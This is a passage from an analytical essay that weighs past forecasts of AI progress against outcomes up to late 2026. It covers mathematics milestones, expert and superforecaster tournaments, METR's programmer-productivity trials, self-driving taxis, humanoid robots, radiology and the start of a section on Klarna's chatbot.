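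"Routinely" now seems fair. The rest of the wording is harder to satisfy, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, and people had posed these famous problems. Whether AI can also choose theorems worth proving is less clear.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Outcome by December 2026 | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years (2019) | Met in 2019 | Alexander |
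| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 years (2021) | Not met | Rivière and Denain |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 years (2023) | Met in 2023 | Alexander |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 10 years (2026) | Met in 2021 | Alexander |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 years (2026) | Not met | *JARVIS* |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 10 years (2026) | Met in effect in 2026 | Associated Press |
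| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 years (2051) | Met in December 2025 | Axiom |
| Generate and prove top theorems | 50 years (2066) | Proofs in 2026, choice of theorems unclear | djbinder |

These medians come from respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues also combined them with answers from people who gave probabilities for fixed dates. The combined medians are 8.4 years for LEGO, 11.8 for the race and 43.4 for theorems. By those figures, LEGO is about two years overdue and the robot runner is about two years early, but the assessments of laundry and mathematics do not change.

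Forecasters were further off on the order of the milestones than on most of the individual dates. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry three decades before it won the Putnam mathematics competition, but it won the Putnam first. Grace and colleagues report a similar mistake in the 2023 survey, where respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, prove publishable theorems in 22, and solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within three years, but Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that no robot had even attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer.

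### A tournament that included climate technology

A separate set of forecasts helps show whether experts are simply too cautious. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025.

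Four of them concerned AI test results, and both groups had expected less than AI achieved. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
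| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts forecast more accurately on every row, but both groups made their largest error in mathematics, the field where machines can most easily check answers. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Forecasts for climate technology, by contrast, were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

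Specialists expected more progress than generalists in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. AI experts may have known something that superforecasters didn't, or specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to progress fast enough to match that optimism. Six questions are too few to tell which explanation is right. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

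The institute also found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks. People who forecast benchmarks well disagreed about what would happen by 2100, so a good record on test scores is little help in judging which longer-range beliefs to trust.

### Forecasts overtaken within a year

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds of the institute's regular expert panel, LEAP, which began in June 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter put the chance above 81% and a quarter below 30%. AI met that condition in September 2026 and again in November.

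The median expert's 60% forecast for a solution by 2040 was respectable, with a Brier score of 0.16, but it was much worse on timing. Assuming the expert saw the same chance of a solution in each year the problem remained open, 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year. The first solution came little more than a year after the panel answered, and the implied chance of one by then was only 6 or 7%.

The panel also underestimated AI on the FrontierMath benchmark. The median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 on its three easier tiers, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. The median member of the public had predicted 50%, so the public underestimated AI by more than the experts did.

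Across the questions as a whole, Murphy and colleagues found small and rarely statistically significant differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The computer scientists should have stood out if practitioners were especially prone to misjudge mathematics. At that time superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts.

By spring 2026, superforecasters had come to expect two central milestones slightly sooner than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. For AGI, which the institute defines without physical work, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that most panelists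 will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The three-year gap is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since their median forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2039 and a 25% chance of AGI after 2065.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple version of domain proximity bias, in which closeness to software leads experts to forecast earlier dates than generalists do, both for a software test and for AGI. But the panel's "experts" include economists and policy specialists as well as people who build AI, so comparing them with generalists would not reveal a bias confined to engineers.

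The experts' forecasts for software tasks also imply an oddly abrupt slowdown after 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the best 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, and eight hours in the middle of 2030, which implies a doubling about every 34 months after 2026. Superforecasters' forecasts imply a doubling about every 15 months in that later period. Many respondents may have expected progress to slow abruptly, or they may equally have answered each question separately, as respondents to the older surveys seem to have done. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the gain that the median expert expected by the end of the year had arrived within three weeks of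 the survey's opening.

### When forecasters expected too much of AI in software

Nearly all the wrong forecasts about software and mathematics so far have predicted too little progress, but several recent ones about programming predicted too much.

In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, many forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of real bugs for AI to fix, to rise from 72% to about 90% by the end of the year. Some argued that companies tune their models for this benchmark in particular, and others that scores tend to rise quickly once they begin to climb. The final score was about 80%. Epoch AI thought the arguments were sound and found the result slightly puzzling, since faulty questions probably make up only 5 to 10% of the test. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey's aggregate forecast across all its benchmarks was about right, but its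 forecast for AI companies' revenue was too low.

The AI Futures Project published a widely read scenario, *AI 2027*, in which automated coding leads to superintelligence within that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* calculates that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecasters, who follow coding very closely and based a general forecast on it, had overestimated how quickly AI would progress.

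The clearest overestimate comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), an experiment in which METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on large, mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, economists predicted 39%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. AI made the tasks take 19% longer. Afterwards, the programmers still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

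METR ran a larger follow-up study in late 2025, which it discussed in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the earlier trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The table applies all these percentages to a task that takes an hour without AI.

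| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 37 |
| Programmers' forecast | 46 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 48 |
| Measured, early 2025 | 71 |
| Measured, late 2025, returning programmers | 49 |
| Measured, late 2025, new programmers | 58 |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate the benefit, because some programmers who relied on AI stayed out of the study and others left out the tasks they expected it to help with most. The second study is therefore reasonable evidence that the slowdown had ended, but it doesn't reliably show the exact size of the speed-up.

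The trial measured how much AI helped a particular kind of expert, not what AI can do alone. Someone who knows a project thoroughly gains less from an assistant that doesn't, and the projects had high standards for documentation and style that benchmark problems lack. A programmer could therefore predict AI's scores correctly and still misjudge its usefulness. The result is still troubling for forecasts that depend on programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, because the programmers in the trial misjudged even the direction of the effect after doing the work themselves on code they knew well. The AI Futures Project's current model partly depends on such estimates.

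It is weaker evidence of a bias specific to practitioners. Economists, who don't write software for a living, made almost exactly the same forecast as the machine-learning experts. The programmers, who were closest to the work, made the most cautious forecast of the three groups.

### What the direction of the errors implies

The forecasts for laundry, Python and the Putnam fit the pattern that domain proximity bias should produce. They were too early for physical work and about right or too late for code and mathematics. The forecasts for the running robot do not fit this pattern, and neither do those for games or those in the METR trial, where forecasters expected too much in a domain they knew.

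The fit is also less informative than it looks, because forecasting a single milestone doesn't involve any weighting. The wrong date for the Putnam shows only that researchers misjudged how hard the competition would be for AI.

Judging by the 2016 answers, overweighting familiar fields would have made a general forecast later, because researchers thought mathematics would be the hardest field for AI. As a rough guide to each kind of work, the medians were 10 years for software, 42.5 for mathematics (the average of the Putnam and theorems), 7 for office work (the essay) and 8.5 for physical work (the average of the three robot milestones). With the invented weights used earlier for a forecaster who leans on familiar domains, 50% on software and 30% on mathematics, the average is about 19 years. With the weights assumed to reflect the labour market, it is about 9. Averaging dates is crude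 and an essay is a poor proxy for office work, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

In 2016 the pooled forecast was 45 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which depends on the last task that AI masters, and 43.4 years for proving theorems. The similarity may be a coincidence. But if researchers did regard research mathematics as close to the highest level of intelligence, they misjudged which tasks would be hardest for AI. The proofs of 2026 came about three decades earlier than forecast, but they did not bring the ability to fold laundry.

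The same weights would now make forecasts more optimistic. Mathematics has gone from the most distant milestone on the list to one of AI's strongest fields, so a forecaster who still considers it the hardest field has a reason to expect every other milestone sooner. Forecasters' past pessimism about mathematics doesn't rule out such optimism today.

LEAP could test for this bias. Its panel gave AGI dates in April and May 2026, before AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. If the institute repeats the question, it could also ask the same people about a few ordinary professions. If the AGI date moves much earlier while the dates for nurses' paperwork, contract law and accounting stay the same, that would suggest the panelists are giving mathematics more weight than its share of the work. If all the dates move together, the panelists are relying on progress in mathematics to transfer to other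 work, and the remaining question is whether it will.

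## What went wrong in forecasts about driving and robots?

In 2017, senior executives were predicting that self-driving cars would arrive within a few years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) lists 20 of their dated forecasts and reports that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. People inside the industry also made forecasts that were too early, which suggests that practitioners didn't misjudge driving only because they know software better.

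### What the companies promised

A company's promise isn't a pure forecast, because it can also attract investors and customers. Brooks thinks many people paid for Tesla's driving software because they expected their car to work as a driverless taxi soon. More recent promises have had mixed results:

| Company and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | Tesla cut the target in November to about 60 |
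| Tesla, 2025 | Robotaxis in six more cities by the end of 2025 | None in any of the six |
| Waymo, by January 2025 | Two more US cities in 2025 | Met, with Austin and Atlanta |
| Waymo, 2025 | Five more US cities in 2026, making ten | At least 13 areas by November 2026 |
| Waymo, by May 2026 | One million paid rides a week in 2026 | More than 500,000 a week in mid-November |

Brooks records the Tesla targets and Waymo's plans for new cities. The count of 13 areas comes from Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. In May, when Waymo was already giving 500,000 rides a week, the Miami Herald reported the ride target. In mid-November, Fortune still put the figure at only "more than half a million".

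Waymo's forecasts were more accurate, but they were easier to make. Waymo already had a working service and was predicting how fast it would expand, which depends mostly on adoption. Tesla still had an employee in the front seat of every taxi, so its targets depended on a capability it didn't yet have. The table therefore isn't evidence that car builders have become better at forecasting capability.

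Brooks's count of zero also depends on a strict definition. He counts a car as driverless only if no human helps it at all, and Waymo's remote staff help its cars when they get stuck. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts Waymo at level 4 on the industry's scale of automation and dates its public driverless service to 2020, in Phoenix. A level 4 car does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions, such as within a mapped area, while a level 5 car does so everywhere. If level 4 counts as driverless, some of the 18 forecasts might be late instead of unmet.

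The right standard depends on the question. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to work unaided, so a car that needs remote staff doesn't meet that standard. For someone who wants to know whether a taxi will turn up without a driver, a standard that allows remote help makes more sense.

### What researchers expected in 2018

Researchers have less to gain from forecasting an early date than a company selling cars does. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached people at random at three AI conferences in summer 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked respondents for the probability that level 4 vehicles would be available by the end of 2019, and the probability that level 5 vehicles would be available by the end of 2021.

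Judging by the IIHS's dates, level 4 driving automation arrived about a year late, and level 5 still didn't exist in July 2026. The paper doesn't give the respondents' probabilities, so readers can't calculate a Brier score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used these questions, and two others about near-term events, to look for overconfidence. Of 157 experts, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to at least one event. Some of them will have been right, since level 5 didn't arrive, but about a quarter of the experts had treated an event as impossible or certain when forecasting up to three years ahead.

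The respondents also estimated the share of all paid tasks that AI could feasibly perform. The median answers were 21.5% for 2018, 40% for 2023 and 60% for 2028. Respondents gave an even chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. The forecast for 2023 is hard to check because it covers every paid task, including physical ones, and the researchers didn't weight tasks by hours worked.

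The answers are slightly inconsistent. If the share of tasks AI could do rose steadily from 40% in five years to 60% in ten, it would pass 50% after about seven and a half years. But when Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked directly when AI would be able to do half of all tasks, the median date for an even chance was ten years away. As in the larger surveys of AI researchers, the form of the question affected the forecast.

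The choice of conference made a much bigger difference. One of the three was about human-level AI, and its attendees gave dates roughly half as far away as the others did for the more ambitious milestones. Students, academics, engineers and executives didn't differ clearly once the researchers accounted for the conference. This supports the idea that optimists choose to work on general AI, but gives little support to the idea that writing software every day makes people optimistic. The published version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), highlights a 1-in-10 chance that AI would outperform people at 90% of tasks within the decade.

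### Driverless cars in late 2026

The forecasts were too early, but driverless cars did arrive. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
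| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, this means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

The IIHS independently reached a similar result using data from about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. The difference in reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo had 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

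Both comparisons cover only the places where Waymo chose to drive. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Brooks noted in January 2026 that the company hadn't said when it might serve cities with heavy snow. A forecaster can conclude that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. That is a large achievement, but well short of driving anywhere a person can.

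Freeways have been the main setback. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo told regulators in June about more than a dozen such cases and later resumed the service. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it.

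California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them. It said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. The ban concerns capability as well as adoption, because California wants evidence that the cars can reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles.

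The 2016 survey's pooled forecast for automating the job of truck driver was 2027, which hasn't arrived yet. Waymo's taxis are only indirect evidence about that forecast, though long-distance trucks spend much of their time on the roads where Waymo's cars have had trouble.

### Rare events and costly mistakes

Serious crashes are so rare that companies need a great deal of driving to find out whether a system is safe. At the human rate in Waymo's data, a serious crash happens about once in 4.8 million miles. If a system has λ serious crashes per million miles, the chance that it has none in n million miles is

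e^(−λn)

A company whose cars have had no serious crashes needs about 14 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that its system is safer than human drivers. This is the distance at which e^(−0.21n) falls to 0.05, where n is the number of miles in millions. It would take 100 test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, almost three years to cover that distance, and a major software change could mean starting again. By contrast, a company can test a system on a set of programming problems overnight.

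Many different situations also cause trouble, and most of them are rare. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. In April 2026, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, an empty Waymo detected a flooded road and drove on at reduced speed.

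Brooks encountered a stranger case outside his own house. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load from a truck on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk at the car three times to make it back away. He thinks any human driver would have understood what was happening and turned round. He infers that the car finally left because a remote worker redirected it.

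Each of these events is unusual for one driver but routine for a large fleet. A system that handles 99.9% of miles without trouble would complete about 99.5% of five-mile trips, so a passenger could ride in it for months and think the problem was solved. A fleet making 500,000 such trips a week would still fail on about 2,500 of them. Time horizons for software tasks are usually measured at a 50% or 80% success rate, which would be far too low for a taxi.

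A single failure can also have far worse consequences than a bug in an ordinary program. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was ahead of Waymo in running a regular taxi service in central San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle, and Cruise wasn't entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in 2024.

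Driving forecasts could therefore be too early even if forecasters gave driving its proper weight. But experience with software may also have contributed to the early forecasts. Programmers can often release a product that mostly works and fix it later. Someone used to this might wrongly apply the same expectation to driving and think a good demonstration will become a finished product within a year or two, which is a different error from misjudging how much weight driving deserves.

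### Robots have to touch things

Driving is easier to automate than most physical work because a car has to avoid objects rather than handle them. Brooks points out that a car also has only three main controls: steering, engine power and brakes. A humanoid robot has about 80 joints and has to keep its balance while using them.

Brooks argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing. A robot that helps someone out of bed must sense how the person's weight is shifting and respond with the right force. He thinks current training tries to remove forces and inertia from the problem, as if the robot were a character in a video game. AI can learn language from an enormous amount of written text, but there is no comparable record of touch, and a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't show how hard their fingers press.

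This argument is about what robots can learn from the data companies now have, so it could fail if companies found a cheap way to record touch. Brooks is confident that it will hold for ten years, but he is less sure of his further claim that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

### Moravec's paradox and its critics

The gap between mathematics and housework looks like a case of Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so our brains do both without conscious effort and we don't notice how difficult they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

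Brooks notes that by the age of four, children can walk through a cluttered house they have never visited and open doors with unfamiliar handles. He adds that a nine-year-old could do nearly everything a delivery driver does, if the parcels were light enough. No robot has come close to this in a public demonstration.

Narayanan's objection is that people who believe the paradox consider only the tasks their own field finds interesting. Sorting a wider set of tasks shows why this matters:

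| | AI can do it | AI can't yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for most people | Hold a conversation, drive on city streets | Fold jeans at a normal speed, carry a parcel up unfamiliar steps |
| Hard for most people | Win at Go, prove famous theorems | Wire a new house |

The paradox describes only two of the four boxes. If all four contain many tasks, how hard a task is for humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines, whether humans find it easy or difficult.

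The evolutionary explanation has problems too. Vision is ancient, but recognising objects in pictures was one of the first great successes of deep learning, the training of large neural networks with many layers. A better explanation may be that photographs were plentiful and people could label them cheaply. On that account, folding clothes is hard for AI because good training data is scarce and attempts are slow, and it matters little how long ago the skill evolved. A defender of the evolutionary explanation could answer that recognising objects in pictures is only a small part of what a child does visually when crossing a cluttered room.

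Both explanations are reasons not to use AI's mathematics scores to predict when household robots will arrive. The data explanation is more useful because it identifies what would have to change for progress to speed up. The paradox alone gives no dates, and anyone relying on it would have been surprised when a humanoid robot outran the best human runners in 2026.

### Robots in homes and factories

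Robots are reliable at narrow jobs in places arranged to suit them. Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of one- and two-armed factory robots between 2012 and 2018. One in Oregon ran for 35,236 hours, or about four years nonstop. Another company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, but robot hands with fingers have improved very slowly.

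General household work is far less advanced. In the tests that Rivière and Denain collected, even the leading laundry robots took several times as long as a person. Brooks's criticisms of humanoid robots in January 2026 were more basic:

- Their grasp is usually a slow pinch, and the companies haven't shown fingers handling several small objects at once.
- When companies demonstrate handling in person, a human operator controls the robot remotely, and plans for customers' homes also rely on remote operators.
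- The robots run for minutes, not hours, on a battery and can't recharge themselves.
- They are unsafe to stand near when they walk. Cutting the power, which is the normal emergency stop for an industrial robot, can make a balancing robot fall on someone.

Lighter robots would do less damage when they fell but would be too weak to support an elderly person. These are Brooks's judgments from watching the industry, not results from a standard test. He also has a commercial reason to doubt humanoids, because he now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. But some people who make humanoids agree with him. He quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which the technology chief of Agility Robotics said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

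Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. One chief executive, whom Brooks cites without naming, expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030. The AI experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues mostly gave a low probability to the rapid scenario for that year, which includes robots that can help in any home or factory. Brooks predicts that deployed robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He allows that it may improve markedly, so scoring this forecast would require deciding in advance what counts as pathetic.

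### A roboticist's scorecard

Brooks's predictions test domain proximity from the other side, because robotics is the work he knows best. He published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Many have the form "no earlier than" a given year. He updated the scores in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction made in 2018 | No earlier than | Result so far |
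|---|---|---|
| Robot delivers a parcel from van to house, in a laboratory | 2025 | Not done |
| Robot gets around almost any US home, in a laboratory | 2026 | Not done |
| Robot in use that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | 2021 | Phoenix in 2020, by the IIHS's account |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
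| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | 13 to 15 areas |
| The next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" | 2023 | Language models in 2023 |
| Conversational agent with long-term context, in a laboratory | 2023 | Partly done, in Brooks's view |

His forecasts about robots have been excellent and, if anything, too optimistic. He expected the parcel and home demonstrations to be possible by now, and says he overestimated how much research money would go into care for the elderly.

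Brooks did worse on driving. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service that he admits "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would not arrive before 2032. He defends the prediction by pointing out that remote staff help the cars. This fits what he meant by "driverless", but it also means that a sceptic can avoid being wrong by insisting on the original wording. In 2026 he relaxed the definition for his forecast about 50 cities, which carried little risk because Waymo would have to quintuple its number of cities in 2027 to prove him wrong.

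Predictions that give only an earliest date are also hard to get wrong. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2090 or never. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" for every robot would have the same perfect score so far. Brooks took a greater risk when he also gave a latest date. For example, he expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says that forecast is in grave danger of being wrong.

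Brooks's record on language models is harder to assess. He correctly predicted that something new would dominate AI from about 2023 and that researchers would already have published the key idea. He admits he had no idea it would be language models, and a year beforehand he thought it might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. Counting the prediction as correct is also generous, because language models are a form of deep learning. Brooks describes them as built from the same kind of networks with many more layers.

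His later comments on them were too pessimistic. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning that an AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Two years later he wrote about massive investment and the craziest hype he had seen in fifty years. In January 2026 he called programming a "narrow" field in which language models had made real progress, and said more training didn't necessarily make them better. That November, Anthropic's Claude helped find the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

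Brooks also says that the first time he used ChatGPT, it invented functions for a program he was adapting to a new Apple chip. He knows that coding assistants have improved much since then, but an early failure he saw firsthand may have stayed in his mind, just as recent successes stay in a programmer's mind.

The scorecard roughly fits the idea that people forecast best in the domain they know, but it fits a simpler explanation almost as well. Robots have advanced slowly and language models quickly, so anyone who doubted both would now look right about robots and wrong about language models. Brooks isn't consistently pessimistic, though. He expected electric cars to reach 30% of US sales perhaps as early as 2027, and their share was below 8.5% in 2025. He also tries not to forecast what he doesn't understand. In 2018 he nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but he left that out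 because he knew nothing about how people price it.

The strongest evidence of his expertise is that he gave specific reasons for doubting robots, such as unfamiliar stairs, door handles and the need to control force, and robots still struggle with these. A general sceptic could have guessed that progress would be slow but probably wouldn't have named the obstacles. He doubted language models because they invented facts and lacked memory. Those problems were also real, but they slowed progress much less.

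## What went wrong in forecasts about work with people?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do a better job within five years, or ten at most. Ten years have now passed, and *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since his forecast and that hospitals can't find enough of them.

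### Radiologists and the scans they read

| Radiologists in the United States | Latest figure | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists (2022) | 38,306 | Up 12% |
| Practising radiologists per 100,000 people (2022) | 11.5 | Up from 11.1 |
| Doctors training in radiology (2024) | 5,630 | Up 23% |
| New training places a year (2025) | 1,449 | Up 33% |

These figures come from Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. Young doctors are also still choosing radiology. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that hospitals filled 97.6% of their 1,241 places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, down from 98.4% the year before.

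Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have reduced the number working today. Training takes five or six years, so at least four annual intakes that began after the advice have now finished. At 1,090 to 1,449 places a year, four intakes amount to 4,400 to 5,800 doctors, or 11 to 15% of the 2022 workforce.

AI has nevertheless become useful at the task Hinton had in mind. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Some also draft an interpretation or suggest a diagnosis. Wu worries that trainees will trust these systems too much, because people can safely delegate a task only if they know enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

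The best evidence on results comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and most scans then went to one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists in that group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. This is a large gain, but a radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial doesn't show that AI would do better alone. It also covers only one kind of image and one disease.

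In 2025 Hinton said he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI and become more efficient. This clarification makes his forecast much more defensible, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, since whether to train them depends on the whole job.

Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures such as guiding a catheter through a blood vessel. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if AI speeds up the reading of scans, doctors spend more time on the rest. That can only go so far, because at some point the other doctors have all the advice they want. Growth in scanning probably prevented job losses in radiology. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

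A simple calculation shows how growth can outrun automation. If the number of cases grows by a fraction g, and AI saves a fraction s of the working time per case, the number of radiologists needed changes by the factor

(1 + g)(1 − s)

With 25% more cases, AI has to save 20% of radiologists' time to keep their number constant. Rad AI, a company that makes software for writing the conclusions of radiology reports, says its software saves close to an hour per shift. That is at most 12.5% of an eight-hour shift, so hospitals would still need about 9% more radiologists.

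Rules would also have kept AI from replacing radiologists, even if it had read every scan perfectly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be liable if an AI missed a tumour.

Hinton's main error was therefore about what the job involves, and adoption widened the gap between forecast and outcome. He was less wrong about capability, and for some kinds of image he may not have been wrong at all. Commentators make a similar mistake in the other direction when they treat any shortage in the scanning department as a refutation. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) sets his forecast beside a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners and position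 the patients, whereas Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, who read the images.

The shortage is also unlikely to settle the matter soon. *Crossing the Finish Line*, from the American College of Radiology, projects a workforce 20.9% larger by 2055 if doctors keep leaving at recent rates, with demand up by 17% for MRI scans and 25% for CT scans. The shortage would then stay about the same. Such a projection depends heavily on how much reading AI takes over in the next thirty years.

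Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists is the closest thing in medicine to a case of domain proximity bias. Image recognition was then the great success of his own field, with large sets of labelled pictures and published scores. He seems to have seen a radiologist's day as mostly image recognition, and so gave almost no weight to consultations. The work he knew was image recognition rather than software or mathematics, but the reasoning is the same. Still, this is one remark by one man, and people remember it because it turned out badly. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that year were far more cautious about medicine, and gave an even chance that surgeons would be automated by 2053.

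### Klarna's chatbot

Customer service looks much easier to automate than medicine. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology and said it did the work of 700 full-time agents. In December, Fortune (2024) reported that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski had used an AI-generated double to present the company's results, to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. In February 2025, he said AI could already do all jobs.

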